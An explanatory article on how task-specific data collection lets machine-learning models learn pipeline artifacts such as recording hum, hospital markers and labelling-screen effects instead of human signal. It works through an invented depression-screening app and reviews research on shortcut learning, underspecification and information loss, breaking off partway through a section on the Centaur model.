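# How task-specific data collection can make models learn the collection pipeline instead of the people behind the data

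## What the collection pipeline is and what it means to learn it

Machine-learning models learn from examples instead of hand-written rules. When the examples come from people, such as voice recordings, lung scans or opinions of a text, someone has to collect them, usually for one task and on a fixed budget. The collection pipeline is every step between a person and a training example: recruitment, instructions, instrument, sampling, filtering, labelling, processing and storage. Each step leaves patterns in the data. When those patterns correlate with the right answers, a model can score well by relying on them. With medical data, its score then reflects how a clinic records its patients more than what illnesses they have.

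### From a voice to a training example

Suppose a university team wants a phone app that screens people for depression by the sound of their speech. The project is invented, but many of its details come from real datasets. The team recruits patients through two psychiatric clinics and healthy volunteers, the controls, through a campus mailing list. One of the patients, Anna, is a 52-year-old woman.

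Recruitment brings in Anna because she had already sought treatment and was willing to take part. It misses depressed people who never see a doctor, and the app is presumably for them. It also creates differences between patients and controls besides the illness. For example, the patients may be older, and more of them may be women. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) reports a gender bias in DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection of clinical interviews in North American English, and shows that this bias can reduce the accuracy of models trained on the audio.

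Then an interviewer follows the team's instructions and asks Anna about her sleep and her family. The recording includes her answers but not what she might have said about other topics. The questions themselves can mark her as a patient, since an interviewer who hears that Anna is in therapy will ask how it is going, and a control rarely gets that question. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained text classifiers on the interviewer's words alone in three depression datasets. On the Italian Androids corpus, one such classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms), while the same kind of model reached 0.79 on the participants' own words. On the separate test interviews of DAIC-WOZ, however, the interviewer's words gave a lower F1 than the participants' words, 0.53 compared with 0.68.

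The next stage is the microphone. Anna speaks into a laptop in a consultation room, much as *The Relationship Between Speech Features Changes When You Get Depressed* (2023) reports that participants in the Androids corpus did. The controls in the invented project wear headsets in a quiet booth. The microphone records Anna's voice but not her face or posture. The recording also includes the hum of the ventilation, the echo of the room and the effect of her distance from the laptop.

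Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, trained classifiers on five clinical speech datasets, using either the full recordings, only the first second, or only the stretches without speech. In a dataset of people who stutter, classifiers given only the silent stretches identified the recording site with an F1 of 0.89. In the depression dataset, classifiers using one set of acoustic features scored 0.66 on the full recordings and 0.67 on silence. This is weak evidence, because 209 of the 275 participants are not depressed, and labelling everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66 on the weighted F1 that the study used. With features from a large speech model, classifiers scored 0.74 on silence, the first second and the full recording alike. That is somewhat above that baseline, and the participants' speech can hardly explain it, because 84% of the first seconds contain no speech.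 The study does not identify which cues the classifiers used.

In the invented project, the team clips the audio. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with DAIC-WOZ. They removed the interviewer and the silences, then joined every five consecutive utterances, which produced 6,545 clips from 189 people. Clipping keeps Anna's words and tone but loses the long pause before she answers, which a psychiatrist might well have noticed. It also leaves dozens of clips in the same recognisable voice.

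Each clip now needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. The team uses the PHQ-8, an eight-question symptom questionnaire, and counts a score of 10 or more as depression, as DAIC-WOZ does. The resulting yes-or-no label is the same for a score of 10 as for the maximum of 24, and it doesn't show which symptoms produced the score. The cut-off is also a mark of the pipeline. In the Androids corpus, psychiatrists diagnosed depression using a clinical manual, so "depressed" means something slightly different there.

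Last, the team filters out recordings that are noisy or shorter than a minute and stores the rest as compressed files. This keeps clear, fluent speech and removes people who say very little, who may include the most depressed patients, so the remaining patients talk more than patients generally do. If the clinics and the campus compress their files differently, that difference stays in the data too. Anna's data is now a few dozen clips, each labeled "depressed" and each from a particular source, meaning the site, device, dataset, annotator or session an example came from.

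### What a model takes from the clips

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. The training procedure feeds it a clip, compares its output with the clip's label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with other clips many thousands of times. The procedure does not distinguish the flatness of a voice from the hum of a ventilator, because using either one reduces the error if it correlates with the label.

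The model turns the sound in a clip into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, and bases its prediction on that list. Few teams now train this step from scratch. Most start with a foundation model, which its developers trained on broad data so that others could reuse it for many tasks. *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same move towards large-scale pretraining and reusable components across research on people. To find out what a representation contains, researchers freeze it and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on top. Source prediction means training a classifier to identify which source or dataset an example came from, as Jouaiti and Ma did with the stuttering recordings. For tissue images, a robustness index measures whether an image's nearest neighbours in the representation share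 its biology more often than its hospital.

In their main experiment, Yeh and colleagues measured how much test accuracy depends on whether the test speakers also appear in the training data. They built two training sets of 5,117 clips each and one common test set of 714 clips from 38 speakers. One training set contained other clips from those 38 people and the other contained none. A speech foundation model trained further on the overlapping set classified 97.65% of the test clips correctly, compared with 58.74% when it was trained on the set without overlap. Calling everybody healthy would be right for 133 of the 189 participants, about 70%, although the balance in the test clips may differ. The model trained on the overlapping set also carried enough information to identify the speaker 91% of the time, where guessing would succeed in under 3% of cases, so it could in effect recognise a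 speaker and repeat the label it had learned for that person.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) offers a common explanation for failures like this, drawing on older warnings such as Torralba and Efros's 2011 work on dataset bias. Of the many decision rules that fit a training set, only some also fit a test set from the same source, because rules that merely memorised the training examples fail there. Fewer still keep working when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that works on data collected like the training data but fails when the collection changes. In the paper's toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere,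 because it had relied on location and ignored shape.

For the depression app, testing on a random fifth of the team's own clips is a same-source test. A new-source test needs data from a site, device or protocol absent from training, such as a third clinic. Even Yeh and colleagues' stricter split was not a new-source test, because it changed the speakers but kept the same interview and equipment.

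### The "recorded differently" test

Human structure means regularities in how people perceive, judge, speak, move or fall ill that would remain if someone recorded the same people in another way. A pipeline trace is a feature of the data that would change. If Anna were recorded in the campus booth with a headset, the hum would disappear, but her flat intonation would presumably stay. Her voice would stay too, so the shortcut in Yeh and colleagues' experiment relied on human structure. The pipeline contributed by putting clips of the same person on both sides of the split.

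Researchers rarely collect the same data twice using different procedures. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, did something close to this for labels. They had 917 annotators, people hired to assign labels, judge 3,000 tweets, and randomly gave each annotator one of five versions of the labelling screen. The share of hate-speech labels was 26.8% when the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared together, and 33.5% when annotators went through all their tweets for hate speech first. Because the tweets were the same and the screens were randomly assigned, the screen probably caused the difference. Models trained on the five sets of labels also differed modestly. If each model had learned the effects of its own screen, we would expect it to do better on labels from that screen, but the models did not. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data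 and its (dis)contents*, report a larger effect for images. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet collection by its original procedure, changing how many annotators had to agree produced vastly different datasets.

Because the test holds the people fixed, it cannot detect the effects of recruitment. Survey methodology, the study of how to collect data by asking people, covers both problems. Its total survey error framework, which dates back to the 1940s, separates errors of representation from errors of measurement. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* describes this as separating "who you talk to" from what you learn from those conversations. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, apply the distinction to labelling. A health insurance survey conducted in doctors' waiting rooms will overestimate how many people are insured,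 and a labelling job will produce skewed labels in the same way if the people who take it tend to label differently from those who don't. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, extend the framework to posts and clicks, which people produce without a researcher asking them anything.

The parallel with survey error has limits. A hum on every recording would bias a survey of loudness, but it would not give a classifier a shortcut, because it does not differ between the labels. The survey error framework also serves more to list sources of error than to measure them. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, concede that most surveys never estimate all its components because doing so is too burdensome. Machine learning rarely has even such a list, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) finds that the theoretical literature mostly leaves out the design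 and collection stage.

### Where the test gives no clean answer

An annotator's dialect is a human trait, but how much of it enters the data depends on whom developers recruit. Chatbot developers often hire people in the Global South to compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. Some commentators traced chatbots' overuse of "delve" to Nigerian English. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked this against a large corpus of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia and India, and Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 raters, nine in ten of them from Africa, who preferred research summaries with more of the overused words by 52.4%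 to 47.6%. The study had no raters from richer countries for comparison, so this small preference may be regional or general.

The popular example is shaky, but the puzzle remains. A Nigerian annotator would judge in the same English whatever interface they used, so the dialect is human structure. Its share of the dataset, however, is a result of hiring. A chatbot for Lagos might need more of the dialect, and a chatbot for every English speaker might need it in proportion to how many of them use it.

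Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. If the same patients were X-rayed at another hospital, the token would change but their illness would not. The token is a trace of the pipeline, but the difference in pneumonia rates is real. The hospital is a confounder, a variable tied to both the input and the label that makes the two appear related. The local rate of pneumonia is useful to a model that is only used in those hospitals, as it would be to a doctor there, but it doesn't help the model at a new hospital.

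Some answers, finally, exist only because an experimenter asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they held no opinion, or put a preference together on the spot from the wording in front of them. In ratings of how harmful certain prompts were, dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. (Dropping annotators also changes whose views remain, so some of those flips may have little to do with noise.)

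An answer isn't a trace of the pipeline just because someone asked for it. Anna might never have mentioned her sleep unprompted, but if she reports the same bad nights to a doctor and to a web form, the content is hers. An answer that reverses when the question is reworded does belong to the pipeline, at least for anyone who wants to know what people value; a designer studying that form would want to measure the effect of the wording. Many cases lie in between. Someone who picks one answer over another in three contexts out of four has a weak leaning, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

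In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) express the same choice in a formula. They write an observed label as *Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*, where *μ* is the item's true label, *β* the error from the item's difficulty, *ρ* the annotator's steady tendencies and *σ* momentary noise, such as the effect of tiredness. This version assumes that an item has the same true label for everybody, so it counts steady differences between annotators as error. In a second version, for matters like hate speech, the true label may differ for each annotator, and those differences can be what the data should preserve. They offer a statistical check of which version suits a dataset, but the check only describes how annotators behave and cannot settle what a product should do with that behaviour.

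Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and the distinction between human structure and pipeline trace depends on which solution is intended. The ventilation hum is an easy case, because no screening app should depend on it. The team has to say who will use the app, and where, before it can classify Anna's age, her accent or the rate of depression at her clinic as one or the other.

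## Why training for accuracy favours traces of the pipeline

The invented depression app shows how ordinary training can lead a model to the hum of a ventilator. Let *S* stand for a human signal, here the flat intonation of a depressed speaker, and *N* for a pipeline trace, here the hum. *Y* is the label, depressed or not depressed. The argument has four steps:

1. Each recording carries both *S* and *N*.
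2. The team recorded most patients in the clinics and most controls in the campus booth, so *N* goes with *Y*.
3. Training keeps any change to the model that lowers its error on the labels.
4. The best predictor of these labels therefore uses *N*, provided that *N* adds something to what *S* already shows.

The argument is about the best possible predictor for this dataset, so it holds even if the code has no bugs and the network has no weaknesses. Ordinary training moves a model towards that predictor, although some training methods change the objective to block shortcuts.

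### Combining the two cues

Bayes' rule says exactly how to combine *S* and *N* if they are independent given *Y*. Independence here means that among depressed speakers the hum is as common behind flat voices as behind lively ones, and likewise among the controls. On a logarithmic scale, the odds of depression are then a sum:

ln odds(*Y* | *S*, *N*) = ln [P(*Y* = 1) / P(*Y* = 0)] + ln [P(*S* | *Y* = 1) / P(*S* | *Y* = 0)] + ln [P(*N* | *Y* = 1) / P(*N* | *Y* = 0)]

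The first term reflects how common depression is in the dataset. The other two are log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more often a cue occurs with one label than with the other.

Suppose half of the speakers are depressed, so the first term is zero. Intonation matches the label 80% of the time, so it adds or subtracts ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. The hum matches the label 90% of the time, because nine in ten patients spoke in a clinic and nine in ten controls in the booth. It adds or subtracts ln 9, about 2.20.

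| Intonation (*S*) | Hum (*N*) | Sum | Probability of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | present | +3.58 | 97% |
| lively | present | +0.81 | 69% |
| flat | absent | −0.81 | 31% |
| lively | absent | −3.58 | 3% |

When the hum and the intonation point to different labels, the hum is more likely to be right. The most accurate rule is therefore to label a recording "depressed" if it has a hum, regardless of the voice, and this rule is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy will also be about 90% on held-out speakers recorded in the same rooms.

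Then a third clinic adopts the app, where the hum is unrelated to depression. If every room there has ventilation, the model labels everyone depressed. If half of the speakers are depressed, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a rule based on intonation alone would stay at 80%. A hundred times more recordings from the old rooms would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the 80% and 90% accuracies more precise.

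If the hum matched the label only 75% of the time, its log-ratio would be ln 3, about 1.10, and the model would follow the intonation whenever the two cues disagreed. The hum would still affect the model's confidence, since a flat voice would mean a 92% probability of depression with the hum and 57% without it. If an app ranked patients by risk, the hum would therefore still affect their ranking in the new clinic.

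A second human signal would help even when the hum matches the label 90% of the time. Suppose the app also measured pauses, and that these matched the label 80% of the time, independently of the other two cues. When the two human signals agreed, their combined log-odds of ln 16 would outweigh the hum's ln 9. The best rule would then be right 92.8% of the time in the old rooms and 80% of the time in the new clinic.

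### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe is a real example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image network on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was the label for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The odds of a pneumonia label were therefore about 43 times as high for an X-ray from Mount Sinai as for one from the NIH. The hospital was also easy to recognise. A network trained to identify it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

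The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Within a single hospital's images, where the hospital's identity cannot improve the ranking, the same network scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

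Pooling the hospitals clearly inflated the internal score, but the results don't show that it damaged the network. Networks trained on one hospital scored even lower in Indiana, 0.725 for the NIH and 0.756 for Mount Sinai. All of the Indiana estimates are rough because only 39 images there were positive.

A controlled experiment in the same study isolates the cause. Zech and colleagues drew training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana. The internal gain is well established, but the loss in Indiana is less certain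 because the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Removing the metal token from the scans would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The problem could also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the visual differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

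Even the difference in pneumonia rates came partly from the pipeline. Some of it reflected the patients themselves, since most of those at Mount Sinai were too ill to travel to the radiology department. But the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two datasets used.

### When the weaker cue wins

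Trained networks do not always follow the arithmetic above, by which they should rely on an intonation that matches the label 80% of the time rather than a hum that matches it 75% of the time. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

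To vary a feature's reliability and strength independently, the researchers built artificial inputs of 100 numbers, each a mixture of two hidden features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was right less often, but they could make it much stronger in the input. Some reliance on a less reliable feature can be optimal when the two features are correlated, so they compared each network with the statistically best classifier. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and the difference was larger for deeper networks. When the features were the colours of a circle and a square, an image network also favoured the larger shape, even if that shape's colour was the less reliable guide.

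In photographs that pair water birds and land birds with different backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped a network classify birds in front of the "wrong" scenery. A ventilator's hum is like such a background because it is present in every fraction of a second of a recording, whereas flat intonation only emerges over a sentence. If availability works in sound as it does in pictures, the hum has an advantage beyond how well it predicts the label.

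A closely related idea is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They made images with a handwritten digit on one half and a vehicle on the other, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to find the label, but networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference.

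In another of their datasets, the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while more complex features could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simplest one, so the bias lowered their accuracy even on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues showed this on datasets they had designed to test it, and they conjecture that it holds more widely.

Theory partly explains why training favours these traces. In an idealised network, the error along each pattern in the data shrinks in proportion to e^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is training time, *η* is the step size and *λ* is larger for patterns that dominate the data. A trace shared by most examples can have a large *λ*, in which case the network learns it early. Hermann and colleagues proved that when two features are equally predictive, a simple nonlinear network favours the more available one, but a linear network does not. Their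 proof assumed that examples of the same kind vary very little.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped that assumption and found a bias in linear networks too. In their simplest case, the data form clusters that lie in perpendicular directions, and the trained network gives each direction a weight of size

*w* = *πm* / (*v* + *πm*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* the distance of its centre from zero and *v* the average spread within clusters. With no spread, *π* cancels out and a large cluster gets no advantage. With *m* = *v* = 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one holding 5% gets 0.05. So the common pattern keeps its greater influence after training has finished. Lim and colleagues also report that shortcuts were more available than the true labels in two photographic datasets. That evidence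 is weaker, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting what the network predicted.

The preference for simple features also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar two-part images and replaced the standard activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, with learned ones. Depending on the function, the network relied more on one part of the image or the other. Changing the function did not eliminate shortcut learning, but it showed that standard training does not have to favour the simplest feature.

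### What tuning and more data change

Tuning a model for the best test score can also increase its reliance on a trace. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression on data whose labels depend only on a core feature and random noise. A second feature is correlated with the core feature but gives no further information about the label. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the model on average learns no dependence on the second feature. Developers usually add such a penalty because it reduces errors caused by noise. They proved that the penalty giving the lowest error on data of the same kind lies in a range where reliance on the second feature is positive and rises with the penalty. The best-scoring model can therefore rely on a trace even if the trace would add nothing once the core feature's exact effect was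 known.

The amount of data matters as well, which qualifies the claim that more recordings from the old rooms change nothing. That claim is true of the best predictor, but a real model may need a lot of data to get there. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For *n* examples, each candidate rule has a cost of

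*L* + *n* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cause. A simple rule is cheap at first, and a more predictive rule catches up as *n* grows.

In the version of the app where the hum matches 75% of the labels and the intonation matches 80%, encoding a label takes 0.81 bits with the hum alone and 0.72 bits with the intonation alone. If the intonation rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, the total length of the rule and the encoded labels would be shorter with the hum until there were about 11,200 clips. Beyond that, intonation would give the shorter total, so more data from the same rooms would fix the problem.

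More data can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the most predictive rule first works out the source and then applies whatever holds there, as a network does when it recognises Mount Sinai and raises its estimate of pneumonia. Marty and colleagues write this rule as

P(*y* | *x*) = Σₑ P(*y* | *x*, *e*) P(*e* | *x*)

where *x* is the input and *e* the source. It is complicated, so a model may adopt it only when the dataset is large. They tested this with images of handwritten digits that carried small watermarks from source-specific sets. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data the networks switched to the watermarks. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The images were small and the cues cleanly separated, however, and real recordings mix many partial cues. The result doesn't tell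 a hospital how many X-rays are too many.

### Equal scores, different rules

If the hum and the intonation each match the label 80% of the time, a model that follows the hum and a model that follows the intonation both score 80% in the old rooms. At the third clinic, the hum model scores 50% and the intonation model still scores 80%. The team could not have told which model it had from overall accuracy on the old recordings.

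In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this situation underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish it from structural failure, where the best predictor for the training data has to use the trace. The 90% hum is a structural case, as is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Giving up the 90% hum lowers a team's score on its own test from 90% to 80%, whereas in the underspecified case the team can switch to the human signal without lowering its score.

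To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same system several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Fifty image networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference.

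The problem persists in recent speech models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, once with each of six random seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The version with the best audiobook score did worst on Common Voice. All six started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only details such as the order of the training examples.

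For Black speakers in a third dataset, error rates differed by up to 4.68 points between seeds, but the uncertainty interval researchers would normally report for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Adapting the model on 960 more varied hours reduced the effect of the seed without removing it. Ginjala and colleagues did not identify the cues behind these differences. Some versions may have relied more on the sound of audiobook recordings, but the experiment shows only that scores on the audiobook test did not distinguish good versions from bad ones.

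Comparisons between models also become less reliable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two runs of one medical imaging model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two separate models is weaker evidence that one is better. If a hospital chooses between two products based on one test score each, the difference in scores may come only from the random seeds used in training.

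### When using the trace is rational

Like the local rate of pneumonia, any trace can be worth using as long as *N* keeps its relation to *Y* wherever people use the model. In the worked example, following the hum is more accurate than following the voice as long as the hum matches the label more than 80% of the time. If a share *f* of the app's users come from old clinics and the rest from new ones, the hum matches the label for 0.9*f* + 0.5(1 − *f*) of them. That share exceeds 0.8, making the hum worth using, only if more than three-quarters of the users come from the old clinics.

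A developer can rarely count on that. Replacing a scanner or moving a department can break the relation even if the model never leaves the hospital. It is also safer for the hospital to enter the known local rate of disease in the first term of Bayes' sum, where it can be updated, than for the network to infer the rate from a metal token.

Some cues predict the label consistently across hospitals but still make a model useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and score well at many hospitals. In an emergency department, it might miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet and have no tube.

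## Discarding signals judged irrelevant to the task

The arithmetic for the depression app was based on the assumption that every recording contains both the voice and the hum, but that depends on what the team chose to keep. Teams discard signals before storage when they leave out a sensor, trim sessions, delete failed attempts or record only the moments they expect to matter. In the app, the laptop never films Anna's face, clipping removes her pauses, and dropping short recordings removes the people who say least.

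Training can also make a model discard information that is still in the stored files, because the labels don't require it. The team can reverse that loss by retraining the model with other labels, but it cannot recover a pause it never saved.

### The data-processing inequality

Let *X* be the full recording, *Z* the version the team stores, and *Y* whatever a model should predict. The mutual information I(*Y*; *X*) measures, in bits, how much *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If the team makes *Z* from *X* without consulting *Y*, then

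I(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

This is the data-processing inequality. In words, no processing of a recording can add information about *Y* that the recording did not already contain. The proof splits the information that *X* and *Z* jointly carry about *Y* in two ways:

I(*Y*; *X*) + I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *Z*) + I(*Y*; *X* | *Z*)

The bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero because *Z* adds no information about *Y* once *X* is known. The loss is therefore I(*Y*; *X* | *Z*), which cannot be negative. It is zero only if the stored version keeps all the information about *Y* in the recording.

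How much information is lost depends on the choice of *Y*. A written transcript of Anna's interview may preserve all the information about which topics she discussed, but almost none about whether her voice trembles. A signal is irrelevant only to a particular task, so a team that deletes it assumes that nobody will want to use the data for a different task.

The condition about not consulting *Y* also matters. If the team re-records noisy controls but not noisy patients, the stored files can contain information about the label that the original recordings did not, and all of this added information comes from the pipeline.

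The inequality concerns how much information is present, not how easily a model can extract it, so cleaning up a recording can still improve a model in practice. A foundation model can also draw on knowledge from other data. It might fill in a pause typical of a 52-year-old patient, but it can't recover the pause Anna made.

Deleting a human signal can also make a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. In the earlier example, intonation and pauses each match the label 80% of the time. Intonation alone carries 0.28 bits of information about the label, and the two together carry 0.46. But without the hum, the best possible accuracy is 80% whether or not the model uses the pauses, because it has to guess when the two cues disagree. A team that tested the pauses on clean recordings would see no gain in accuracy and could reasonably delete them.

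Deleting the pauses becomes harmful when the recordings contain the 90% hum, because intonation can outweigh the hum only when combined with the pauses. Without the pauses, the best rule is to follow the hum again. Performance would drop by 2.8 points on the team's own test and by 30 points at the new clinic.

### What the labels leave behind

In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) called the loss of information during training "supervision collapse". A network that learns to sort images into fixed classes may represent little about an image beyond which training class it resembles. To show this, they took photographs from classes absent from training and found each one's nearest neighbours in the representation. The neighbours often came from a superficially similar training class instead of the photograph's own class. As part of their remedy, they treated single images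 as classes of their own during some of the training, so that the network had to retain details that distinguish one image from another.

A model can score better on its original task while losing more of the information that other tasks need. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2021), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues compared training objectives for ImageNet classifiers. Several objectives raised accuracy by separating the classes more sharply, but the resulting frozen representations were substantially less useful for other tasks. The choice of objective made little difference once the researchers retrained the whole network for the new task, so the damage mostly affected representations reused without retraining.

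Training on more detailed labels can make a network keep more of the information in its input. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on a large version of ImageNet with labels at different levels of detail. Networks trained on the most specific labels did better when transferred to the standard 1,000 classes. The paper also proves, in an idealised model, that a network trained on coarse labels learns only the common, easy features, while one trained on fine labels also learns rarer features, which help on examples where the common ones are weak or missing. In its experiments on photographs of plants and animals, detailed labels helped only when they followed a meaningful hierarchy and fit the later task.

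The effect can be small. *What Makes ImageNet Good for Transfer Learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) found that merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 coarser ones only slightly reduced the network's performance when it was reused for object detection. This suggests that training the depression app on the eight symptom scores might preserve more about a voice than training it on one yes-or-no label, but the gain would need testing.

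Supervision collapse does not reliably remove traces of the collection pipeline. Training rewards a network for keeping a hum that predicts the depression label, but not for keeping a tremor unrelated to it.

### Reasons to collect less

Keeping every signal takes a lot of storage. An hour of speech sampled 16,000 times a second, at two bytes a sample, takes about 115 megabytes. An hour of compressed video at five megabits a second takes about 2.25 gigabytes, nearly twenty times as much.

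Video of Anna's face would also make her easy to identify. European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, so a clinic cannot film patients just because the footage might be useful in a later project. The law also defines relevance by purpose, but by default it excludes the extra data that a researcher would collect to keep every option open.

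Selective collection can also reach a decision with fewer samples, an idea the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose an interviewer asks yes-or-no questions to decide between two diagnoses, and each answer independently points to the correct one 80% of the time. Following the majority of five answers gives the correct diagnosis 94.2% of the time. Stopping as soon as one diagnosis leads by two answers is right 94.1% of the time and takes 2.9 questions on average. (Each successive pair of answers has a 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 probability of agreeing, which ends the interview, so the average is 2/0.68.) A clinic that only wants a diagnosis therefore has little reason to ask the remaining questions.

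Ending interviews early can affect a model later trained on them. If the interviewer records depression once the answers favor it by one, but rules it out only once they favor the opposite by three, interviews with depressed patients will tend to be shorter, and a model could use interview length to predict the label.

### Centaur and the text of 160 experiments

Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments, is the subject of the best-documented dispute over what a model learned from a stripped-down record. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur and Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments rewritten as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one participant's session and contains the instructions, followed by the stimulus, the key the person pressed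 and any feedback for each trial. To make Centaur, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on these transcripts, counting errors only on the participants' responses.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The score was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

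Binz and colleagues also tested it on changed tasks:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar two-step task with a new cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice between three slot machines, when training had none with exactly three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a domain absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

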